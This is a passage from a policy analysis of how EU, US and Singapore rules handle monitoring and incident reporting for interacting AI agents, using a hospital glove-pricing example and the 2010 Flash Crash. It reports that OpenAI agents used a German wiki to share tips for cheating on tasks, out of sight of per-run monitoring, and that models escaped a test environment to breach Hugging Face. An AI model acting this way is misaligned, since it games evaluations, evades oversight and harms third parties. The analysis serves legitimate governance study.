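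In practice, however, the two articles do not yet cover any system. Both concern providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Article 72 also requires providers to check compliance with Section 2 of that chapter, which does not apply yet either. Article 111(2) exempts any system that a provider puts on sale before the postponed date. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

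Articles 72 and 73 formally apply already, but providers don't have to comply with them until December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products. An authority that tried to enforce them earlier would have trouble showing that any system was legally high-risk. A provider that starts collecting data now does so voluntarily, but without records from before December 2027, it will have no baseline for measuring what its agent has learned.

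### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
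- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if it involves critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

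The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains these terms and sets some high thresholds. Under the draft, an infringement of fundamental rights would be reportable only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale. Property damage would count only if it prevents the owner from using the property as intended and exceeds 5% of the purchase price. The hospital's gloves cost 15% more than before, but nothing was damaged, so the overpayment would not count even if the purchasing agent were a high-risk system.

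After an incident, the provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft lists software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files among the changes to consider. An agent that learns may make such changes by itself. The rule restricts what the provider does in its investigation and does not clearly require the provider to stop the agent's ordinary learning. If the agent rewrites its memory every night and the provider reports on the fifteenth day, the memory may have changed fifteen times. The provider should copy the agent's full state as soon as it learns of the incident, then pause the learning or let only a separate copy keep learning.

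Under the July amendment, some reports go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This applies mainly to systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure. If two agents jointly cause harm, one provider may therefore have to report it to the AI Office and the other to a national authority.

### One system, one event, one cause

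The best-known criticism of the draft guidance is that it does not fit harms involving several systems. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that it assumes a single faulty system, a single occurrence and a simple link from cause to harm. They want the guidance to recognise that interaction between systems can produce unexpected behaviour, and to include cumulative harms. They also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to have ways to report incidents.

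Harm can have more than one cause under the draft, so the complaint about a single cause is only partly right. The draft treats an incident or malfunction as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. Suppose two electricity companies use AI safety systems from different providers. One system disconnects a line whenever the load gets too high. The other responds by moving the load to the next line, which the first system then disconnects too. This continues until a transformer burns out. The transformer would have survived if either system had not acted, so both are causes.

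The test fails when either system would have destroyed the transformer by itself. Removing one would not have saved it, so neither counts as a cause. However, the draft refers to the harm "in its concrete form", so a provider might still have to report if its system made the damage happen earlier or differently.

Establishing that a malfunction or incident occurred comes before establishing causation, and is harder. The draft describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the documentation states, and an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. In the electricity example, both systems did what their documentation described. The draft also gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example, but each system behaved as expected and only the combination was unexpected. Each provider could therefore argue that it had nothing to report. Fernández Ashman and colleagues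 identified this gap, and the sentence they propose would close it.

The draft covers gradual harm better. One of its examples of a reportable infringement is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, which is a pattern over many decisions. But one part of the definition of a widespread infringement, which covers similar infringements in at least three countries at once, applies only if "the same operator" commits them. If several companies' agents produce the pattern together, that part does not apply, though another part, which covers harm to people in at least two other countries, still could.

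Many of the examples in the article also fall outside Article 73, which applies only to high-risk systems, so rewording the guidance would not make them reportable. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite fuel pricing in Germany, the 2010 Flash Crash, a cyberattack that used Anthropic's Claude, and Russian propaganda that AI models repeated. Pricing fuel, trading shares and answering general questions are not on the list of high-risk uses. Their example of false data spreading between AI systems that control a power grid fits Article 73 much better. They also expected the guidelines to become legally binding in August 2026, but such guidelines interpret the Act and do not bind courts. The July amendment has since delayed the duties in practice.

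The simplest correction is to adopt a definition of an AI incident that the draft already quotes in a footnote. It comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and covers an event or "series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of "one or more AI systems" leads to harm. Because it includes use as well as malfunction, it would cover the two electricity systems. The European Commission writes in the draft that it seeks to align with the OECD wherever possible, and it could use this wording in its interpretation of Article 73 without asking legislators to change the Act.

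It is unclear whether it will. The consultation on the draft guidance ended on 7 November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted in the summer of 2026 that the final guidance had not yet appeared, and there was still no sign of it in early December. Until it appears, the wording that Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised is the only official interpretation available.

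### What other rules cover

The European Commission now offers one online tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints under the Act, which partly meets the demand for more ways to report. An outsider who suspects that two systems are causing harm together can submit a report, but the tools do not give them access to either system's records.

Several agents may also legally count as one system. The Commission's May 2026 draft on which systems are high-risk treats linked agents that serve a single high-risk purpose as a single AI system. If one agent reads CVs, another scores interviews and a third combines the results, their provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by describing each as a minor tool. The provider would also have to monitor how the agents work together, since their joint output is the system's performance. Under Article 73, a communication failure between the agents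 would count as a malfunction of that one system.

This covers many of the multi-agent products that a single company sells, but not interacting agents that have different purposes. An applicant's letter-writing tool serves the applicant and the screening agent serves the employer, so it would be strange to treat them as one system. The draft also makes the provider's stated purpose the main test for uses such as recruitment (Mondaq, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*), but providers do not state a purpose for combinations they never planned.

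Competition law covers some of the remaining harms. EU law prohibits companies from making agreements or engaging in concerted practices that restrict competition, including through software. If two wholesalers told their agents to keep prices up, an authority could act without relying on the AI Act. It is harder to act against agents that reached high prices by observing each other, as Calvano and colleagues' sellers did, because companies may generally adapt to their rivals' public prices. Competition law is of little use when agents harm people by accident, as the two electricity systems did.

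### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

EU rules address interaction most directly in the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. These models can do a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for many products. Their providers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to models that pose "systemic risk", chiefly the most capable ones.

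The code lists tendencies, or "propensities", that providers should consider when they identify and evaluate a model's risks. Two of these are collusion with other AI models or systems, and miscoordination or conflict with them. Together, they closely match the three kinds of failure that Hammond and colleagues distinguish. Before releasing a model, a provider that follows the code therefore has a reason to run tests like Vaid's, in which an agent sees a teammate's cheat. Article 72, by contrast, only mentions interaction and leaves the provider to work out what could go wrong.

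But an agent's behaviour depends on more than its model's tendencies. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the same model failed far more often with one agent's software than with another's. A model provider can test for collusion in typical set-ups, but not with the memory that a customer's agent will have built up by next year. Whoever builds the agent would have to repeat the evaluation, but the code does not apply to a company that only builds agents on someone else's model.

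The model rules also set their own deadlines for reporting incidents, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists. The table compares these deadlines, in days, with those for high-risk systems.

| Event | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 | 2 |
| Widespread infringement | 2 | No separate deadline |
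| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 |
| Death | 10 | 10 |
| Other serious harm | 15 | 15 |

Model providers must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They can group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest one. Grouping would suit harms from interaction between AI systems, which may be many small events with a common cause.

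These rules have the same weakness as Article 73, which is that their deadlines depend on harm. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that there is no obvious deadline when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no concrete damage. If agents began to accept each other's faulty work, for example, no deadline would clearly apply until this caused damage. The duties also apply only once a model is on the market, so they may not cover a failure during internal testing. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident was reportable, but similar ones in future may not be.

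Unlike the rules for high-risk systems, the rules for models already have an active enforcer. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of which covered the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office could therefore ask the largest developers now how they test for collusion, more than a year before any authority can ask a recruitment company for its interaction analysis.

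### Guidance from the United States and Singapore

Outside the EU, two government documents come close to covering the subject, and neither is binding. One is NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, which draws on practitioner workshops and published research to describe what makes monitoring difficult. Its six categories cover whether a system works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people experience it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with rules, and what large-scale effects it has.

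The publication has no category for interaction with other AI systems, partly because it covers only a system and its immediate components. This limit is sensible for a first survey, but it spreads interaction harms across several categories. A price rise that two agents cause might appear under large-scale effects, and a way of cheating that one agent copied from another company's agent might appear under security or functionality. Each team would see only some of the evidence, and no team would be responsible for comparing results across the other systems involved. A company that uses the six categories can correct this by recording the other system's identity and version under each one.

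Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government launched in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, make named people accountable, apply technical controls, and help people use agents responsibly. It recommends testing agents together as well as individually, because new behaviour can emerge when they work together. It also recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously.

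This advice works best for a company that runs all the agents involved. A bank with ten agents can test them as a group, read all their logs, and withdraw one that disrupts the others. The hospital can follow the advice by capping what its purchasing agent may spend and requiring approval for unusual prices. A cap of €4.20 a box would have stopped the €4.60 order even if nobody knew why the price had risen. The hospital would still need the wholesaler's records to find the reason, and the framework gives it no right to see them.

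## Who can see both sides of an interaction

The €4.60 would be much easier to explain if one person could read the hospital's records alongside the wholesaler's. The table shows what each party could observe.

| Party | Can observe | Cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the hospital's agent | Its own agents' states and messages, across all its customers | The wholesaler's agent's memory and instructions; other providers' records |
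| Hospital (deployer) | Invoices, deliveries, staff reactions | Whether other hospitals overpay too |
| Platform operator, such as an online marketplace | Both sides' messages and prices on that platform | The agents' memories; deals made elsewhere |
| Outside researchers | Public prices and web pages; products they can buy and test | Private messages and the agents' reasoning; often, who runs an agent |
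| Authority | What companies report, and what the law lets it demand | Whatever nobody recorded; often, which company to ask |

Nugteren points out that Article 72 has each provider analyse its own system's interactions, but that providers have no mechanism for combining their findings. Some patterns are visible only in the combined findings. Suppose ten providers each see an average of two unexplained overpayments a month, and one month each of them sees four. A single provider would see four or more by chance in 14% of months, so none has reason to investigate. Together they have 40 cases instead of the expected 20, and a total that high would occur by chance about once in 19,000 months if the cases were independent.

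### The wiki incident

Having all the records does not help if nobody compares them. In spring 2026, AI agents turned DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, into a message board. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was running the agents separately, but they used the wiki to exchange answers and tips for cheating on their tasks. According to TechSpot, one agent posted a tip and another said 14 minutes later that it had worked.

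This was apparently internal testing and not a product on the market, so no duty of post-market monitoring applied. The case is still relevant because the agents influenced one another through a website and several parties each saw a different part of what happened.

Sources differ on the scale of the incident. Nolan reports more than 15,000 edits, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) roughly 17,000 posts, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* roughly 18,000. Part of the difference may come from what each source counts, since ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports both about 18,000 posts and nearly 17,000 identified edits. Sources also differ on the duration, with SiliconANGLE's dates suggesting about a month and Nolan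 reporting roughly two.

The table's dates come from SiliconANGLE, supplemented by Business Today (2026) for the moderator, Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* for the researchers' discovery, and Nolan for the European Commission.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents begin to edit the wiki |
| 2 June | The wiki's moderator notices spam |
| 16 June | The moderator faces a surge of posts |
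| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's network addresses view the wiki; the editing stops the next day |
| July | OpenAI discloses a separate breach, of the AI platform Hugging Face |
| August | Independent researchers find the edits |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the "wiki incident" |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that it has received a report from OpenAI |
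| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing such cases |

The moderator was the first outsider to notice, and had the full text of the posts. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, so even a simple alert based on the number of edits would have triggered on the first busy day. But an edit log does not prove who runs an account. About half the account names referred to OpenAI, but anyone could have chosen those names, and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which many companies rent.

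The researchers, a group called the Nightingale collective, rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They could show what the agents had written and, with fair confidence, whose agents they were. Engadget reports that they could not read the agents' reasoning, which they thought would reveal much more about motives. Volunteers then searched the web for the same odd names and phrases and found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that most of these finds are a handful of posts, that much remains unconfirmed, and that most of the new sites have not been linked to a company.

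Public databases can add errors. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to write its summaries, created two entries for the event, both with the wrong year. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. An official counting incidents from the monitor would have counted the event twice.

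### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI ran all the agents, so only OpenAI could have seen every side of their interaction. Sources disagree about when it found out. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that officials had known for weeks by early September and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The visits on 21 June suggest that someone at the company knew earlier, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) concludes that OpenAI knew before that breach. OpenAI has not said when it found out, and it denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

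The reason the editing could go on for a month is also not public. One plausible explanation is that the monitor reviewed each run separately. It would then have seen only an agent reading and editing an obscure web page, which looks odd but minor, and someone would have had to compare the runs to notice the message board. OpenAI's later disclosures fit this explanation. By mid-October it had published 19 incidents, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that most dated from May or June but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The company has since extended its monitoring to all traffic from evaluations and reinforcement learning, which implies that it did not monitor some of that traffic before.

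In the Hugging Face case, the affected platform saw the harm first. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only when Hugging Face told it, weeks afterwards. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to investigate, but Nolan reports that they had a few days on site and that their remit covered roughly one week of events. The wiki was outside that remit. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. Invited investigators can therefore see more than the volunteers did, but only what the company allows them to see.

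### An incident without a category

NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI said it did not disclose the wiki activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already described. The first reason is somewhat persuasive, since the EU code's deadlines depend on a security breach or serious harm, and The Next Web observes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit either category. No US law required disclosure. OpenAI did send the European Commission a report, but the Commission would not say when it arrived, and such reports are not public.

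The second reason is weaker. Disclosing one agent's cheating does not reveal that the company's agents are using other people's websites to teach one another to cheat. The owners of those sites would want to know, and so would other developers whose agents might read the same pages.

OpenAI's new framework removes much of the problem of categories. AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) reports that the framework covers spontaneous coordination between AI systems at every stage from development to use, even if a case harmed no one and is not part of a pattern. Any employee can flag a case, and investigators then assign it to one of three tracks. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within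 twelve. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party, have no deadline.

Under these rules the wiki incident would probably have qualified for disclosure, but perhaps on the track without a deadline, since it affected someone else's site. A deadline also doesn't help until somebody notices the incident. Three of the four incidents that OpenAI added in October had happened in June, but OpenAI didn't learn of them until August or September. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* calls the process a step in the right direction but objects that it remains internal and voluntary. OpenAI says it wants to work out shared criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Until those criteria exist, if two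 companies' agents used the same message board, each company could have only half of the evidence and nobody to send it to.

### The Flash Crash, from the exchange's records

A financial exchange is in a much better position than the wiki's moderator, because its operator receives every order and knows which member sent it. That is why the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission could reconstruct the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 almost second by second. They published the result that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

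At 2:32 in the afternoon, a fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought many of the first contracts, then began to sell them on, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. According to the report, the sale took about 20 minutes, while the same company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale.

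A simplified calculation, which is not in the official report, shows how the programs drove each other. Let *V*₀ be the ordinary volume per minute, and suppose each contract the fund sells changes hands another *m* times within the minute. Then

*V*ₜ₊₁ = *V*₀ + 0.09(1 + *m*) *V*ₜ

If *m* is 5, the multiplier is 0.54 and volume settles at about 2.2 times its ordinary level. If *m* is 12, the multiplier is 1.17, and volume and selling grow every minute even though no program has changed its rule. A test of the fund's program in a calm market would have found nothing wrong. Shortly before the end, fast traders did pass contracts around rapidly, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds but buying only about 200 more than they sold.

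At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then recovered. In the market for individual shares, many firms' systems had also paused automatically because prices were moving so strangely. Each firm's pause was sensible, but together the pauses left so few buyers and sellers that over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, went through at prices at least 60% away from their value moments before.

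Complete order records did not end the argument about what caused the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that this had contributed to the crash. In 2016, he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. The 2010 report does not mention such a scheme. The records included his orders but did not show that he meant to cancel them.

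### Circuit breakers, an audit trail and self-assessment

US regulators responded with pauses that apply to everyone at once. Each share now has a price band, and trading in it stops for some minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band. Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The 7% limit stopped trading four times in March 2020. A badly chosen limit can make matters worse, because traders hurry to sell before the halt. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after it closed the market twice within four trading days.

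In 2012, the SEC also required a consolidated audit trail, a single database that tracks each order for US shares and options from the first broker to the final trade. Brokers only began reporting to it in 2020. They must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time so that events can be put in the right sequence. The database does not show why a program sent an order.

EU rules place more responsibility on the firm that runs the algorithm. Since 2018, a trading firm has had to test an algorithm before using it and before any substantial update, and to check that it works with each exchange's systems. Each year the firm writes a report assessing its algorithms and controls, which its internal auditors review and its senior management approves. The firm must be able to cancel all its open orders at once. Exchanges must be able to identify which orders came from algorithms and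 which algorithm generated each one.

These duties resemble those in the AI Act and have the same weakness. The test with the exchange shows that a program can send and cancel orders correctly, but not how it will behave alongside the programs rivals use in the future. The firm also assesses itself in the annual review.

### What carries over to agents without an exchange

The labelling rule carries over best. A marketplace for hospital supplies could require every offer to state which agent made it, as an exchange does with orders, and could match both sides' records by time. The German petrol market, which has no such rule, shows why it would be useful. Petrol stations have had to report every price change to the competition authority since 2013, but the reports do not show which stations use pricing software, so Assad and colleagues had to infer this.

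Pauses carry over less well from exchanges to AI agents. An exchange can stop everyone because everyone trades there, and it can watch the price to decide when to do so. The hospital's agent may deal with one wholesaler by message, another through a website and a third through a marketplace, and nobody can halt all three. Each provider could still pause its own agents, but the share trades of 2010 show the danger of many firms pausing at once. A pause for agents that buy essential goods therefore needs a fallback, such as ordering by phone.

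The audit trail is the hardest to copy. The SEC had legal power over a known set of firms that traded standard products, but it still waited eight years for brokers' first reports. Agents exchange text, files and actions, which have no common unit, and the companies involved may not be registered with anyone.

Some agents share an intermediary even without a formal exchange. If the hospital's and the wholesaler's agents both use the same company's language model, that company processes both sides of the negotiation. A payment company may see what thousands of buyers paid. Either company could notice patterns that no agent provider can. But customers send their data for another purpose, and contracts or privacy law may forbid comparing it across customers.

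### Joint investigations and outside notifications

Nugteren proposes connecting the existing observers rather than creating a new one. The brief calls for verifiable identifiers for agents and for guidance from the European Commission and its AI Office on joint investigations. The guidance would specify when providers must coordinate, the minimum information each must share, and what the AI Office does when an incident crosses borders. Nugteren wants pilots first and binding standards later.

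In the glove case, a joint investigation could be quite small. Both providers would give a neutral investigator saved copies of their agents, the investigator would run the four-way replay, and each provider would receive only the four average prices. Neither would see the other's instructions. Some information would still leak, because the hospital's side could infer from the averages how much firmer the new version of the seller's agent is. That leak seems acceptable if the investigation finds the source of 45 cents of a 60-cent rise.

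The other proposal would let researchers, users and civil society send the AI Office substantiated notifications of suspected multi-agent incidents. The wiki case is the best argument for it, because outsiders made the case public but had no official body to report it to that could demand the agents' logs. However, much of what the volunteers found afterwards was unconfirmed, and an office that had to examine every odd post on an old website would soon fall behind, so the requirement for substantiation matters. A notification might have to include saved copies, times and a reason to think that several agents were involved, which the Nightingale researchers could have supplied in August.

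Nugteren also suggests that each party should be responsible for what it can see. A model's developer would document how the model behaves with other agents and say plainly if it has not tested this. Those who know where an agent is used would do most of the testing there. This division of labour is sensible, but it assigns nobody to watch for patterns that are visible only from outside.

### Markets built for monitoring

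Tomašev and colleagues go further and propose markets in which agents can deal with one another only under observation. Every agent would need an unforgeable identity tied to a legally identified owner. A tamper-proof ledger would record transactions and decisions. Gates would control what enters and leaves the market, and important actions outside it would need human approval. Automatic circuit breakers would respond in steps, from slowing certain agents or raising their fees to pausing all non-essential activity.

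Agents would also put down a deposit before risky work, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found them malicious or negligent. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *q* the chance that the overseer catches a cheat, and *f* the chance that it wrongly condemns an honest agent. A deposit *B* deters cheating if

*B* > *G*/(*q* − *f*)

If cheating on an order gains an agent €50, and the overseer catches 10% of cheats and wrongly penalises 1% of honest agents, the deposit must exceed about €556 to deter cheating. An honest agent then loses an average of about €5.56 per order to mistaken verdicts. A better overseer would reduce both figures, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can also be manipulated.

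The paper also acknowledges other difficulties. A market is useful because it affects the outside world, but every way it can do so is also a way it can cause harm. People asked to approve thousands of actions may approve them without looking. Safety checks cost money, so cautious agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for certified safety. The design is meant for a future large network of agents, and nobody has shown that it works at that scale.

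Forlini reports that OpenAI now blocks its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which is in effect the strictest gate. This would have prevented the wiki incident, and a testing laboratory loses relatively little by it. But a purchasing agent behind the same gate could not have found the other wholesalers' prices of €4.05 and €4.10.

### The objections to sharing

Companies will first object that their records are confidential, but for many purposes they don't need to reveal individual records. Suppose three of the providers that count unexplained overpayments have counts of 4, 5 and 3. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one provider adds to its count and the other subtracts. The three might then submit 21, 0 and −9. The secret numbers cancel, so the total is still 12, but nobody outside can work out any provider's count from these figures. The total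 can show that something is wrong across the market but not which pairing is responsible, and a provider can distort it by lying about its count.

Competition law is a more serious obstacle, and its limits on sharing information are justified. If rival wholesalers exchanged current prices or their agents' bargaining rules for safety reasons, they would also be sharing the information they need to keep prices high. Disclosure by an authority can have the same effect. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the actual prices of individual concrete makers to encourage competition. Average prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year, and economists who studied the case concluded that publication had probably helped the firms coordinate.

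The Danish case is an argument against giving the data to rivals, but an authority or independent investigator can still collect them. It can hold the prices, return only delayed totals, and share technical facts such as "version 5.2 exploits quick acceptance" with the provider that has to fix the fault. Providers would still want written guidance on what they may share, since a lawyer who sees any risk of a cartel case will advise them to share nothing.

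The cost depends heavily on how much of the record must be held centrally. By 2024, the US audit trail, which covers only one country's shares and options, cost more than $200 million a year to run. A rule requiring each company to keep its own half of the record and produce it after an incident is far cheaper, but it fails if one half is missing. It is also too slow to stop something like the Flash Crash. Even this rule would burden small providers, which is a reason to start with agents that can spend large sums or affect health and safety.

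The last objection is that whoever watches every agent also watches the people those agents serve. A ledger of agents' dealings would show what individuals buy, which illnesses they ask about and which jobs they apply for. Tomašev and colleagues would restrict sensitive information to vetted overseers, and they list the capture of this infrastructure among the problems governance has to solve. Vetting does not protect against a government that changes the rules or a thief who copies the database. The SEC retreated on this point in 2025, when it exempted firms from sending customers' names, addresses and years of birth to the audit trail.

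For ordinary commerce, separate records that an investigator can combine after an incident seem better than central monitoring, which should be reserved for settings where harm happens quickly and an operator already handles every transaction. Separate records would still leave a gap in the glove case, because the wholesaler's agent is probably not a high-risk system, so an authority could not readily use the AI Act to demand its memory. Nugteren's suggestion of standard procurement terms may help sooner than new law. The hospital could require, as a condition of purchase, that both sides identify their agents, keep the agents' saved states for an agreed period, and open them to a neutral investigator if either side disputes a price.
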